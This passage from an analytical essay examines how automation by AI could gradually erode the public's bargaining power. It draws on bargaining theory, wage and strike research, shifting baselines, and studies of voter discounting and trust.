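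If giving up a share did not weaken the public, the ruler would take 20 points at once and then stop. The public's fear of future weakness makes each loss smaller, but the losses continue until nothing is left. Patience slows them further, and with a δ of 0.99 the process would take 2,500 years.

If the odds respond weakly to each change in share, the losses shrink and the two sides settle at a stable division. If the odds respond strongly, the side that starts ahead eventually takes everything or nearly everything. The public's odds might respond weakly at first, if the people doing the remaining tasks can still hold up everything else, and then collapse when machines take over the last essential tasks.

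Fearon showed that a jump like this can cause a war. In his example, a river separates two states, and a state that gains a foothold on the far bank can conquer the rest of the other's territory. The stronger state might want to promise to stop there, but the weaker one has no reason to believe it. In the model, war breaks out at such a point only if the stronger state would already rather fight than accept the existing division. The control rooms of power stations might be the public's equivalent of the river. The public could let machines take over much other work and still insist on keeping people in those rooms.

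In Fearon's model, what states bargain over is also the source of their strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, separated the two by letting states bargain over both territory and the military resources that will determine their odds in the next round. In his main model they never fight, however fast power would otherwise shift, because the growing state can give up some of its future strength.

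In a two-year example, output is 100 a year, next year's output is valued at 0.9 of this year's, and the winner of a fight takes all output from then on. A fight costs each side 10. With a 70 per cent chance of winning, the public can expect 123 from fighting now. If its chance will fall to 10 per cent next year, a fight then will be worth nothing. Even if the other side offered it all of this year's output, the public would get 23 less than it expects from fighting now, so it fights.

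If the ruler agrees to limits that leave the public with a 36 per cent chance next year, the public can get just over 123 by taking this year's output and waiting, so peace is possible. If the limits keep the public's chance at 70 per cent, the ruler has to pay only 69 this year. The ruler can offer either money or slower growth.

Chadefaux gives two historical examples. In 1922, the United States was on course to overtake the British navy. It signed a treaty with Britain, Japan, France and Italy that limited all their fleets and involved destroying 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951, the Treaty of Paris put French and German coal and steel under a joint authority. The authority had no army, but it could monitor production and so warn each country early if the other began to break the agreement.

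These cases show that states sometimes bargain over power, but not how often such bargains work. Chadefaux argues that many go unrecorded because states hold back quietly to avoid alarming each other. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test.

### When the stronger side would agree

A ruler has reason to accept limits only if a fight would be worse for it. In the earlier illustration, the ruler could buy off a public with a 12.5 per cent chance of winning by giving it one year's output, so the ruler would have little reason to slow the decline in the public's power. A public that wants a slower decline therefore has to ask for one while it can still put up a serious fight.

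Chadefaux found several ways in which such a bargain can fail. In his main model, weapons don't affect how much a state enjoys its territory, so giving them up reduces only its strength. AI systems that replace workers also produce goods, so a ruler who limits them loses income too. When the same thing provides both income and power, bargaining can break down if the growing side cares less about the future than the declining side does. A patient ruler can accept a large concession now because later growth will make up for it. A chief executive answerable for next quarter's profits may be unwilling to do so. Chadefaux warns, however, that researchers cannot easily observe how much leaders value the future.

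Some sources of strength are also hard to hand over or divide. A country can scrap ships, but it can't easily give up experience or morale. A company could delete an AI model, but its engineers would still know how to build another. A first nuclear weapon is hard to divide because it changes a country's position all at once.

Agreements may also not survive a change of leader, because a new government may value power for its own sake and abandon the limits. Opponents of an agreement may turn to violence while the leader who signed it is still in office. In 1930 an assassin attacked Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had signed a naval agreement that the army and much of the political right saw as a betrayal.

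### Slowing automation

Some people building AI have called for a slower pace. Employees of AI companies published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and in September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

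These measures concern the most advanced AI systems. The public's bargaining power also depends on how quickly employers replace people with existing systems, which could continue even if AI stopped advancing. The 1964 committee addressed this problem more directly. It rejected calls to slow technological change until the economy could adapt, but proposed that the government use its licensing powers to control the speed and direction of automation.

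Leicht similarly distinguishes slowing automation from slowing AI progress. He argues that automation should not move faster than institutions can adapt, and he would sometimes obstruct plans to speed it up. He suggests encouraging human roles where AI is weak, requiring human involvement where it improves the result, and helping workers use AI well enough to compete with full automation. He would avoid slowing AI progress itself wherever possible, because he expects it to bring large benefits and thinks a ban would be politically unworkable.

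He also gives AI developers a selfish reason to accept a slower pace. If they move too far ahead of the public, he expects a backlash that could halt their work. In Chadefaux's terms, the backlash is the fight that developers would accept limits to avoid. But the threat works only while the public can carry it out, so the limits could disappear once the public loses its leverage.

Rules that require human involvement have a similar weakness. If a machine could do the whole job and a person is there only because the law says so, a strike gives the employer a reason to lobby for repeal. The job might survive for years without giving the worker much leverage.

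Rivalry is the most common objection to any slowdown. In Chadefaux's simple model of three states, one state may prefer fighting a declining neighbour to weakening itself for the neighbour's sake, because weakening itself would leave it worse off against the third. Similarly, a company that slows down to reassure workers may lose customers to one that does not. A national law could bind every company in a country but not foreign ones, and Leicht expects foreign competition to make a halt very difficult. CBS News reported in September 2026 that President Trump had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

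Rivals can sometimes agree to limit themselves, as the five naval powers did in 1922. Chadefaux's three-state model omits alliances, so it does not rule out such an agreement on AI. But governments might make one to reassure one another more than their own citizens. In 1772, Russia eased Austria's fear of growing Russian power by letting Austria share in the partition of Poland. Governments could likewise agree on a pace for AI that keeps them level with one another while the public in every country continues to lose leverage.

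## Why a loss of bargaining power is hard to see before it is complete

A public can fight, wait or bargain over the pace of automation, but to choose well it has to know how much leverage it has. No official statistic measures this, so people infer it from their pay, job numbers and how the last strike went. All of these can look good while a ruler's need for the public shrinks.

### Threats that nobody carries out

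Emerson's point that power is invisible between demands applies to strike threats. An employer that believes the threat concedes, so there is no strike, and a union that expects to lose does not strike either. A union may therefore go years without striking because it is strong or because it is powerless.

American unions learned how much the threat of a strike had weakened by going on strike. Massenkoff and Wilmers (2024), in *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions*, used a survey that has followed the same American families for decades. Before the 1980s, strikers' wages rose by 5 to 10 per cent. After that they did not rise, and other surveys and union contracts showed no gains in hours or benefits either. Rosenfeld, in *Desperate measures*, found the same in records of nearly every authorised stoppage between 1984 and 2002. Strikes no longer raised pay even in the industries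 and regions where unions were still fairly well established.

Employers had been entitled to replace strikers permanently for decades when, in August 1981, President Reagan dismissed 11,345 striking air traffic controllers and barred them from federal jobs for life. Their union, PATCO, had lost its legal standing by October. The Intercept (2021) reports that the aviation agency rehired fewer than 10 per cent of them, even after President Clinton lifted the ban in 1993. *The Impact of Post-PATCO Labor Relations on U.S. Union Wages* dates a lasting slowdown in union pay growth to 1981. The controllers were federal employees with no legal right to strike, so private employers learned nothing new about their own rights from the dismissals, but they may have learned that an employer could win a strike.

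Massenkoff and Wilmers attribute the change partly to the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike and partly to deeper shifts in the labour market. If they are right about the shifts, unions had already lost some leverage before the strike, and the controllers' defeat both revealed that loss and added to it.

Strikers' pay is an imperfect measure of bargaining power because it leaves out any good deals that unions won just by threatening to strike. In the 1980s, more union members also kept working under expired contracts during negotiations, so the disputes that did lead to strikes may have been the most desperate ones. This selection could explain some of the fall in strikers' gains, but it would have to be severe to explain why the gains disappeared entirely.

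Some workers, such as American teachers, kept their leverage. In *The Effects of Teacher Strikes on Compensation, Working Conditions, and Productivity*, Lyon, Kraft and Steinberg (2024) studied 745 teacher strikes between 2007 and 2024. Five years after a strike, annual pay and benefits were on average 6 per cent ($7,629) higher, and there were 3.2 per cent fewer pupils per teacher. A school district cannot move its classrooms abroad, and it would struggle to hire a whole new staff in the middle of a term. A teacher and a factory worker could therefore look at recent strikes in their own trades and draw opposite conclusions about the bargaining power of workers in general.

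Unions also have fewer strikes from which to judge their bargaining power. Massenkoff and Wilmers found that the share of American workers taking part in strikes fell by 90 per cent between 1970 and 2000. A union that last struck in 1995 may not know how much a strike would cost the employer today.

### Pay can rise while leverage falls

Workers might expect their pay to warn them. If machines were making people less necessary, employers would surely pay them less. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built a model in which this warning can come very late. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can.)

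They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one. As technology improves, machines can do more of the ranking, while people can do all of it. The tasks complement each other, so a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital per worker and σ the ease of substituting one task for another. While people are still scarce compared with machines, output per worker, Y, and pay, w, are

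Y = [K^((σ−1)/σ) Φ^(1/σ) + (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

w = [Y(1 − Φ)]^(1/σ)

Automation has two opposing effects on pay. It raises output, Y, because machines take over tasks that people were spread too thinly to do well. It also lowers 1 − Φ, because the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks. At first the gain in output has the larger effect on pay, but later the crowding does.

With K = 10 and σ = 0.5, the formulas give the results below. The last column applies the output formula to a strike by 90% of workers, assuming the remaining 10% can cover all the tasks that still need people.

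| Tasks machines can do | Output | Pay per worker | Workers' share of output | Output that continues if nine in ten strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% | 11% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% | 15% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% | 22% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% | 50% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% | 92% |

As the share of tasks that machines can do rises from 50 to 70 per cent, workers' share of output falls by 26 percentage points, but their pay rises by 41 per cent, so anyone looking at a payslip would conclude that workers had never mattered more. By the time machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, pay is about three quarters below its peak, and a ruler who kept one worker in ten on the job would keep half of output. Korinek and Suh give an example with a steeper fall, in which σ = 0.2 and pay rises until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks,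 then drops by about 85 per cent.

In this model, a strike by everyone would stop all output at any time before machines learn the last human task. But a ruler only has to win over a small minority to keep production going, and that minority shrinks as less work is left to people.

The table holds capital fixed. In practice automation makes investment more profitable, and more capital raises pay. Korinek and Suh show that the true path of wages lies between the fixed-capital case and one in which investors instantly add all the capital worth adding. In the second case pay rises until the last task is automated. If investors kept adding machines until capital earned only 10 per cent a year, pay would reach 51 when machines could do 90 per cent of tasks, and would fall back to 1 when they could do everything. The 51 is only illustrative, but it means that how much warning people get from wages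 depends on how fast they save and invest.

A fall in pay would not prove that workers are losing bargaining power either. In one of their simulations, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they recover once capital catches up because a long tail of tasks still needs people.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers each skill separately. People with a given skill can do several tasks, and when machines take one, they move to the others. Once machines can do all of them, the workers' pay settles at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. How pay gets there depends on what is holding automation back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only when it becomes worthwhile, and pay doesn't drop suddenly. If firms are waiting for better algorithms, pay drops as soon as the algorithm for the workers' last task arrives. Until then, the workers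 earn a premium because only they can do work that firms want to automate but can't. So a group with soaring pay may be the next to lose its position. Since this happens to different skills at different times, there may be no single year in which most people notice it.

*We Won't be Missed* does not predict that people as a whole will earn less. Restrepo imagines setting aside a zone where a few workers carry on as before AGI. They could produce as much there as they used to, so in a competitive economy total wages outside the zone cannot be lower than that. The argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with machines for them. Even when total wages hold up, labour's share of output tends to zero. Restrepo notes that today, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse", and that after AGI it would not.

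People could end up better paid than they are now and still have almost no bargaining power, because pay depends on what one more hour of work is worth, while bargaining power depends on what would happen if a great many hours were withdrawn.

Job numbers can also lag behind automation. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat a job as a bundle of core tasks that stays with a person as long as one of those tasks needs a human. If every job has five core tasks, and the tasks machines can do are scattered at random among them, then machines that can do half of all tasks can fully take over only 3 per cent of jobs. At 80 per cent of tasks they can take over a third of jobs, and at 99 per cent of tasks, 95 per cent of jobs. Close to the end, the number of jobs and the total income from work shrink in proportion, so average earnings, which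 cover only people who still have earnings, can hold steady or even rise.

The same thing can happen inside one occupation. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that when machines take an occupation's simpler tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so less expert workers leave and pay rises for those who stay. Rising pay in a shrinking occupation is therefore an ordinary result of automation. When machines take the hardest tasks instead, they argue, the work becomes easier to enter.

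High pay for scarce human work may also be temporary. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models AI as getting better at a task as data about it accumulates. In the model, when tasks complement each other, the economy shifts towards those where data is scarce, which are largely the ones people do. This may help wages for a while, but it also produces the data that machines use to learn the work.

### Comparing with the recent past

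If the loss takes decades, people may get used to it and stop noticing. Daniel Pauly described this pattern among fisheries scientists in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). Each generation treated the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal, so a long decline looked small to each of them.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, measured how quickly people stop remarking on unusual weather. They compared more than two billion Twitter posts with local temperature records for the United States to see how often people mentioned weather that was unusual for the place and time of year. People posted less about a given unusual temperature once they had experienced it repeatedly. The best estimate was that they judged the weather against conditions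 between about two and eight years earlier. Judging by the mood of the posts, unusual temperatures still made people as unhappy as before, even though they mentioned them less.

The earlier example of a slow loss shows how this could happen with leverage. The ruler pays 55.2 in the first year and 31.2 thirty years later. Someone who by then remembers only the last five years sees a fall of 4, from 35.2, and misses the other 20.

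Weather is a loose analogy, because temperatures go up and down from week to week, which makes a trend harder to see than a steady fall in pay or union membership would be. Unions, parties and newspapers also keep records, whereas the Twitter users did not need to consult any. A memory of two to eight years would hide a thirty-year decline but not a three-year one, so shifting baselines are a danger mainly in a slow decline, when the ruler can already buy off the public every year.

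Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative" form of disempowerment in which people get richer while their say over the economy declines, and the prosperity masks the loss. They also suggest that it is hard to appreciate how much society's need for people's work protects them, because nobody has ever seen a society without that need.

### Other people's jobs

People may accept that automation is coming and still not expect it to affect their own jobs. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 64 per cent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years. But in another Pew survey that year, *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use in the Workplace*, only 32 per cent of workers expected it to reduce their own job opportunities in the long run.

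This could be wishful thinking, but the two surveys questioned different groups of people and used different wording. The answers could also be consistent: if AI were going to remove a third of all jobs, most people could reasonably expect fewer jobs while only a third expected trouble themselves.

Numerical estimates would make a better test. Suppose 100 workers believe that AI will eliminate 20 of their jobs, and each puts the risk to their own job at 5 per cent. Their estimates of their own risk add up to only 5 lost jobs, so the two estimates can't both be right. Yes-or-no questions can't reveal this error.

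People might also be right that their own jobs are safe in the short run and still draw the wrong lesson. If the path of automation is as uneven as Restrepo thinks it could be, workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do will see others lose income while their own goes up. Those workers have the most leverage at that point, but their rising incomes give them the least personal reason to use it.

### What official figures miss

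Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, though they did not find broad job losses. These young workers are too few to move the headline employment rate much.

AI may not fully explain the gap, since employers who hired too many people during the pandemic would also reduce hiring first. But when workers lose bargaining power through a decline in hiring, the loss is unusually hard to notice. Nobody is dismissed, so there is no dispute or strike. Existing workers may even feel more secure, while the number who could strike in ten years shrinks.

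Firms that expect machines to take over a task can also stop training people for it before the machines arrive, and students can stop learning it. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. If a firm is wrong and still needs people with the skill, they will be scarce, which would give those who remain more leverage for a time. If it is right, nobody will be able to identify when the skill was lost.

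Figures on strikes are incomplete too. *Assessing the Political Aspects of Full Employment* (Petach, 2024) uses government data on American stoppages from 1993 to 2023, which cover only those involving 1,000 workers or more, so a small union that strikes and loses does not appear. Researchers outside government have spent five years tracking American strikes of every size. They found a rise in 2022 and 2023, a sharp drop in 2024 and low numbers in 2025, according to Jacobin's *Strikes Are Down, but Workers Are Rediscovering Their Power*.

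That drop is hard to interpret. Petach estimated that a one-point rise in a state's unemployment rate reduces large stoppages by about 14 per cent, so fewer strikes may only mean workers are more worried about finding another job. They could also mean that employers conceded more readily or that unions expected to lose.

Even the best-known measure of workers' position, labour's share of national income, can be interpreted in more than one way. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as remarkably stable, at around 60 per cent for over a century. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that a falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. Both can be true if the share fell by only a few points, but the first suggests that workers' place in the economy has not changed, and the second that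 automation has been reducing it for decades while raising their wages.

### Perhaps nothing is being lost

When pay is good, employment is steady and strikes are few, the simplest explanation is that workers still have their leverage. If an observer counts both rising and falling pay as signs of declining leverage, no evidence could contradict their theory. The committee that warned of a jobless economy in 1964 thought it saw a loss that had not happened.

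Several economists have given reasons to expect good news to continue. Autor and Kausik estimate that in the United States and eleven other rich countries the labour share is higher than the level that would maximise wages, so more automation should raise pay. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, AI always raises output per worker, and it lowers wages only if machines replace people more easily than existing estimates suggest. Edhan and Hellman's model has the same kind of threshold. If capital earns a third of output, adding artificial labour reduces income from work only when the elasticity of substitution between machines and people, which measures how readily one replaces the other, is above 3. Gans and Goldfarb add in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) that popular measures of how exposed each job is to AI overstate the damage when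 a job's tasks depend on each other, because automating some tasks makes the rest more valuable.

These arguments are mainly about wages, where they are mostly persuasive, but they do not show that bargaining power is safe. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, the same AI that raises pay also shifts income towards capital, because output grows faster than wages. Pay, employment and the number of strikes could look the same whether or not bargaining power is being lost, at least until late in the process. Three other measures would do more to distinguish the two cases.

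One possible measure of workers' bargaining power is how much they gain by striking. If AI is weakening workers, these gains should shrink first in jobs where AI can do much of the work, and hold up in jobs where it cannot. Researchers could track pay before and after each strike, as Lyon and colleagues did for teachers. They would have to compare places with similar unemployment, since unemployment changes who strikes. If strikers in the exposed jobs kept winning as much while AI took over more of their tasks, that would be strong evidence against the claim that AI is weakening workers. But Lyon and colleagues measured gains five years after a strike. A similar study of strikes held in 2026 would not have results until about 2031, which is later than Amodei expects AI to be able to do most jobs.

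Measuring how quickly employers replace strikers would give a much earlier answer. Researchers could record how many days a struck workplace takes to return to normal output, and how much of its output continues in the meantime. The second measure is in the last column of the table. In the model it rises from the start, slowly at first, even while pay is still climbing. If employers took as long to recover in 2028 as in 2018, AI would not yet have given them much of a substitute. However, an employer that expects to recover quickly may tell the union in advance, and the union may then not strike, leaving researchers without a recovery to measure.

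The share of government revenue that comes from work, through income tax on wages and payroll taxes, is the easiest of the three to watch, though it reflects a government's dependence on workers more than an employer's. If a government taxed wages and profits at the same rate in the illustrative economy, work would supply 91 per cent of its revenue when machines could do half of all tasks and 65 per cent when they could do 70 per cent. Pay would be rising fastest in absolute terms over the same period. In real tax systems, an ageing population or a cut in payroll tax also reduces this share. But a fall of several percentage points within a few years, with no change in tax law and little change in the number of working-age people, would be hard to explain without automation.

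Publics don't have to wait for researchers to compile any of this. A union, for example, can hold a one-day strike and see what stops. It would learn roughly how much its members still matter, but the employer would also learn which jobs to automate first.

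## Why people undervalue protection against a future weakness

A union might learn from a one-day strike that its members still matter a great deal, but have good reason to think that in fifteen years they won't. It would have to decide whether to spend money and goodwill now on a protection that it might not need for a decade. People often put off decisions like this. They may care less about the future than the present, or they may doubt that the promised benefit will arrive. Some of the best evidence on voters points to doubt, although the common picture of a short-sighted public assumes that people care less about the future.

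### Putting it off for another year

Ordinary discounting means valuing a benefit less the later it arrives, by the same proportion for each year of delay. The discount factor δ in the earlier illustrations is the fraction of value left after each year. If δ is 0.97, a benefit of 100 in ten years is worth about 74 now.

Suppose a safeguard costs the public 10 now and yields 3 a year from year ten onward, when automation would otherwise start to cut the public's income. The payments start in year ten no matter how early the public acts. With a yearly discount factor δ of 0.97, they are worth 73.7 today, far more than the safeguard costs. With a δ of 0.9, they are worth only 10.5, and anyone slightly less patient would turn the safeguard down.

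Present bias causes a different mistake. It means giving extra weight to costs and benefits that fall now over all later ones. In the standard version, the beta-delta model, a person values a series of payments x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on as

x₀ + β(δx₁ + δ²x₂ + δ³x₃ + …)

Here β is a number below 1 that reduces the weight a person gives to everything after today. Someone with a β of 0.7 and a yearly discount factor δ of 0.97 would take 100 today over 140 next year, but would also choose 140 in eleven years over 100 in ten. When year ten came, they would take the 100 instead.

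Jacobs and Matthews (2008) cite substantial evidence in *Does Timing Matter?*, a paper on how citizens weigh present costs against future benefits, that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. They also note that measured discount rates vary widely with what people are choosing, so a β estimated from choices about money may not apply to politics. The β of 0.7 used here is only an example.

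Now suppose there is a chance, p, that the window closes during any given year. Since the public may not know that the window has closed until it tries to use it, assume that it pays the 10 even if it is too late. Waiting a year postpones the cost but puts all the benefits at risk. If B is the value of the benefits without present bias, a person who expects to act next year if they don't act now will act now when

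pβB > 10(1 − βδ)

People weigh the expected loss from waiting a year against how much better it feels to make the sacrifice next year than today.

| | No present bias | β = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value today of the benefits | 73.7 | 51.6 |
| Apparent saving from paying a year later | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Yearly risk above which the person acts now | 0.4% | 6.2% |

A person without present bias acts even if the yearly risk is well under 1 per cent. A person with a β of 0.7 waits unless it is above about 6 per cent, and at 6 per cent a year the window has a 46 per cent chance of closing within ten years. (If people could see that the window had closed and save their money, the thresholds would be about 0.5 and 7 per cent.)

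Every year, the present-biased person agrees that the safeguard is worth having and intends to pay for it the next year. The benefits weigh more as year ten approaches, and the yearly risk at which they would act falls to about 4.7 per cent by year nine. At a yearly risk of 6 per cent, they would wait two years and then act. At 4.5 per cent, they would wait until year ten, by which time there would be a 37 per cent chance that the window had closed. Part of the problem is that a 4.5 per cent risk sounds tolerable to anyone thinking one year at a time.

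People who know that they procrastinate can do better. At 4.5 per cent, they would realise that putting off the payment this year meant putting it off next year too, and the risk of a two-year delay would make them pay at once. A union could also ask its members to vote now for higher dues starting next year, because present bias discourages people from paying today much more than from committing to pay later.

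### What voters reward

Even patient people may end up without safeguards if they leave the decision to politicians focused on the next election. With elections every four years, a government that adopted the safeguard in year 0 would face the voters twice before anybody received a payment. Voters could punish it for the cost just by judging governments on results so far.

Governments can use the same delay to take benefits away. Jacobs and Matthews cite the political scientist Paul Pierson's account of how Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan cut public pensions. Both scheduled the deepest cuts to begin more than a decade after the laws passed, which reduced the risk of losing votes. Still, short electoral horizons do not have the same effect everywhere. Alan Jacobs (2016) notes in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* that democratic governments differ substantially in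 how willing they are to invest in long-term social goods.

The most direct evidence on what voters reward comes from US natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined county results from the presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with records of storm and flood damage and of federal spending. They separated disaster relief from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, and compared changes within each county over time.

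Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person would increase the vote share of the president's party by about 0.8 percentage points. They detected no such gain from preparedness spending, although they estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. The $7 estimate is imprecise, with standard errors consistent with a range from under $2 to about $13. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

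Despite the title of their article, "Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy," Healy and Malhotra doubt that shortsightedness explains why voters don't reward spending on preparedness. If voters cared only about the recent past, they should have responded more to spending in the year before an election than to spending over three years, but the effects were similar. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term didn't win votes either. However, Jacobs and Matthews later pointed out that these tests compared periods only about two years apart. The results may be weak evidence about how voters value a safeguard whose benefits are ten years away.

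Healy and Malhotra found more support for another explanation, that voters reward money they receive personally. Direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, won votes, but relief to whole communities, such as grants for clearing debris, did not. Since preparedness usually benefits whole communities, voters' indifference to it may have little to do with the delay before it brings benefits. Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether preparedness money paid directly to individuals would have won votes, because too little was paid that way.

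If the same holds for automation, the public will reward a yearly cheque more readily than a legal right or a share of control over the machines, even if the cheque is easier to withdraw. A government seeking re-election would then have reason to offer the cheque.

Voters also weigh safeguards against their other aims. The political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik published a 2020 experiment in which Americans chose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom held positions that violated democratic principles. Only a small fraction of voters put those principles ahead of party loyalty and preferred policies. The choices involved no delay, so these voters were not discounting the future. They cared about democracy, but less than they cared about party or policy. A public might treat a protection against automation the same way.

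Demand for flood insurance shows how attention to a risk can fade. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) tracked the number of flood insurance policies across the United States before and after large regional floods. The number jumped in the year after a flood, then steadily fell to its earlier level. Unflooded communities in the same television market as flooded ones also bought more insurance, but the increase was a third as large. Gallagher found that this pattern best fits a model in which people update their beliefs sensibly after a flood but forget, or never knew about, earlier floods.

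Homeowners who buy insurance after a flood and later drop it change their minds about the risk. They are not necessarily impatient, since the premium is just as immediate in the year after a flood as it is ten years later. A wave of dismissals could similarly make a public willing, for a few years, to pay for a safeguard. But while a homeowner can still buy insurance after a flood, a public that has already seen mass dismissals may have lost much of the leverage it needed to win protection.

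Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, extends the worry to governments. He argues that institutions which respond to one visible crisis after another use up the money and experts they need to prevent slower problems, until they can no longer recover. In his simulations, people lose the ability to contest decisions made by AI within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments adopt standard remedies such as formal ways to challenge decisions. These dates follow from his model's assumptions, and he has no data on voters, so they are not forecasts. His claim that emergencies crowd out prevention fits the American spending figures better than it fits any evidence about AI.

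### Impatience or doubt

Someone who refuses to give something up now for a benefit in forty years may not care about the distant future, or may think the benefit will never come. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that the usual survey questions mix up attitudes to time and to risk, so an experiment has to separate them.

In 2008, Jacobs and Matthews told a national sample of Americans that Social Security, the state pension, would eventually run short of money (*Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, 2012). They then described a reform that would raise taxes and trim benefits modestly now to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. They told one randomly chosen group that the crisis would come in five years without reform, and another that it would come in forty. Support for the reform was nearly 20 per cent higher among those told five years.

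Jacobs and Matthews found that people with little trust in government were less willing to pay for a reform when its benefits were further away. People who trusted the government were about as willing to pay for a benefit forty years away as for one five years away. There was little evidence that the delay mattered because people placed a low value on the future or expected to die before the benefits came. Telling some respondents that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping" and easy to carry out significantly reduced the effect of the delay.

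Jacobs and Matthews could not assign trust at random, so people who trust government may think differently about the future for other reasons, though the result held when they controlled for several of these. Researchers also disagree about how general the result is. In a later survey experiment on policies that would bring benefits only after several elections, people slightly preferred faster rewards, and their trust in politicians made no difference to how much the delay mattered. In both studies, voters were less impatient than politicians tend to assume, but the later experiment does not settle why they are still somewhat impatient.

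In the earlier illustration, doubt about the ruler's promise can greatly reduce the safeguard's value. Consider someone with no present bias and a δ of 0.97, who values next year almost as much as this one. If the ruler has a 5 per cent chance each year of breaking its promise for good, starting as soon as it makes it, the safeguard's benefits are worth about 17 to this person instead of 73.7. If the yearly chance is 7.5 per cent, the benefits are worth slightly less than the 10 they cost, so this person would refuse the safeguard. A pollster could easily mistake that refusal for short-sightedness.

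Campaigners would need to respond differently to present bias and to doubt. Present-biased people need a deadline, or a way to commit now and pay later. Doubtful people need a promise that is harder to break. Reminding them how serious the danger is would do little good, because they may already agree. In the 2008 paper, both the date and trust had the strongest effects when Jacobs and Matthews encouraged people to think about the reform's short-term cost to themselves. This suggests that an opponent of a safeguard could make both problems worse by talking about its cost.

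### The price of giving up work

A public may also undervalue the leverage it already has. One way to find out is to ask workers what they would accept in return for leaving their jobs. Julian Jacobs did this for *What is Work For?* (2026), surveying 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Jacobs, who is not the Jacobs of the pension experiment, works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, the AI company that supported the survey.

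Jacobs offered each worker a guaranteed income for quitting, starting at 60 per cent of their current salary and rising in steps of ten points to 120 per cent, with healthcare, pension and other benefits unchanged. A slight majority would leave for 80 per cent, and about three quarters would leave for their full salary. One in five refused even 120 per cent. In India, 29 per cent refused, but the Indian sample was mostly urban, educated and in office jobs.

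Jacobs explains these answers with a simple model. The lowest income that would persuade someone to stop working is

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW)/α

M is the person's pay, N_W is the value of the meaning, company and status they get from work, N_NW is the value of these they would have without the job, and α is how much they value extra money. Neither the model nor the survey question includes bargaining power, so respondents had no reason to think about what they could still threaten to withhold once they, and perhaps millions of others, had stopped working. This omission hardly matters for one person, since a single resignation does not weaken a national strike, but it matters a great deal if a ruler makes the same offer to everyone. British coal miners faced a real version of this choice when the government offered them redundancy payments.

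Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them asked for less. Among those who accepted some offer, each standard deviation increase in perceived threat was associated with a price 2 to 4 percentage points lower, depending on what the person valued about work. That is $1,200 to $2,400 a year on a $60,000 salary. This is a correlation, and Jacobs warns that pessimistic people might both expect the worst from AI and settle for less.

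If fear does lower the price workers would accept, they may not be making a mistake. Suppose a worker has a 3 per cent chance each year of losing a job for good, with nothing to replace the wages. At a discount factor (δ) of 0.97, that job is worth only about half as much as the same income guaranteed for ever. A discount of 2 to 4 points looks small by comparison. This example is more severe than most job losses, since most people who lose a job find another. But the survey could not record answers below 60 per cent, so it probably understates how much less the most worried workers would take.

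A low price can also be a sign of confidence, since people who were more confident of finding an equally good job asked for less. So did those who valued work mainly for its status, over half of whom said they would use a guaranteed income to look for other work or start a business. An employer can't tell from the price alone whether workers are desperate or about to leave for something better.

The survey shows only weak signs that worried workers turn to politics. Across the four countries, 37 per cent of workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years. In the British part of the survey, among workers who valued work mainly for its company or status, those who thought this more likely were slightly more favourable to redistribution. Jacobs found no clear link among other British workers. Many people who expected to be replaced did not expect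 their industry to suffer. Among workers motivated mainly by status who expected AI to replace them, 54 per cent thought it would increase the number of jobs in their industry. People who think they can move to another job have little reason to demand a safeguard.

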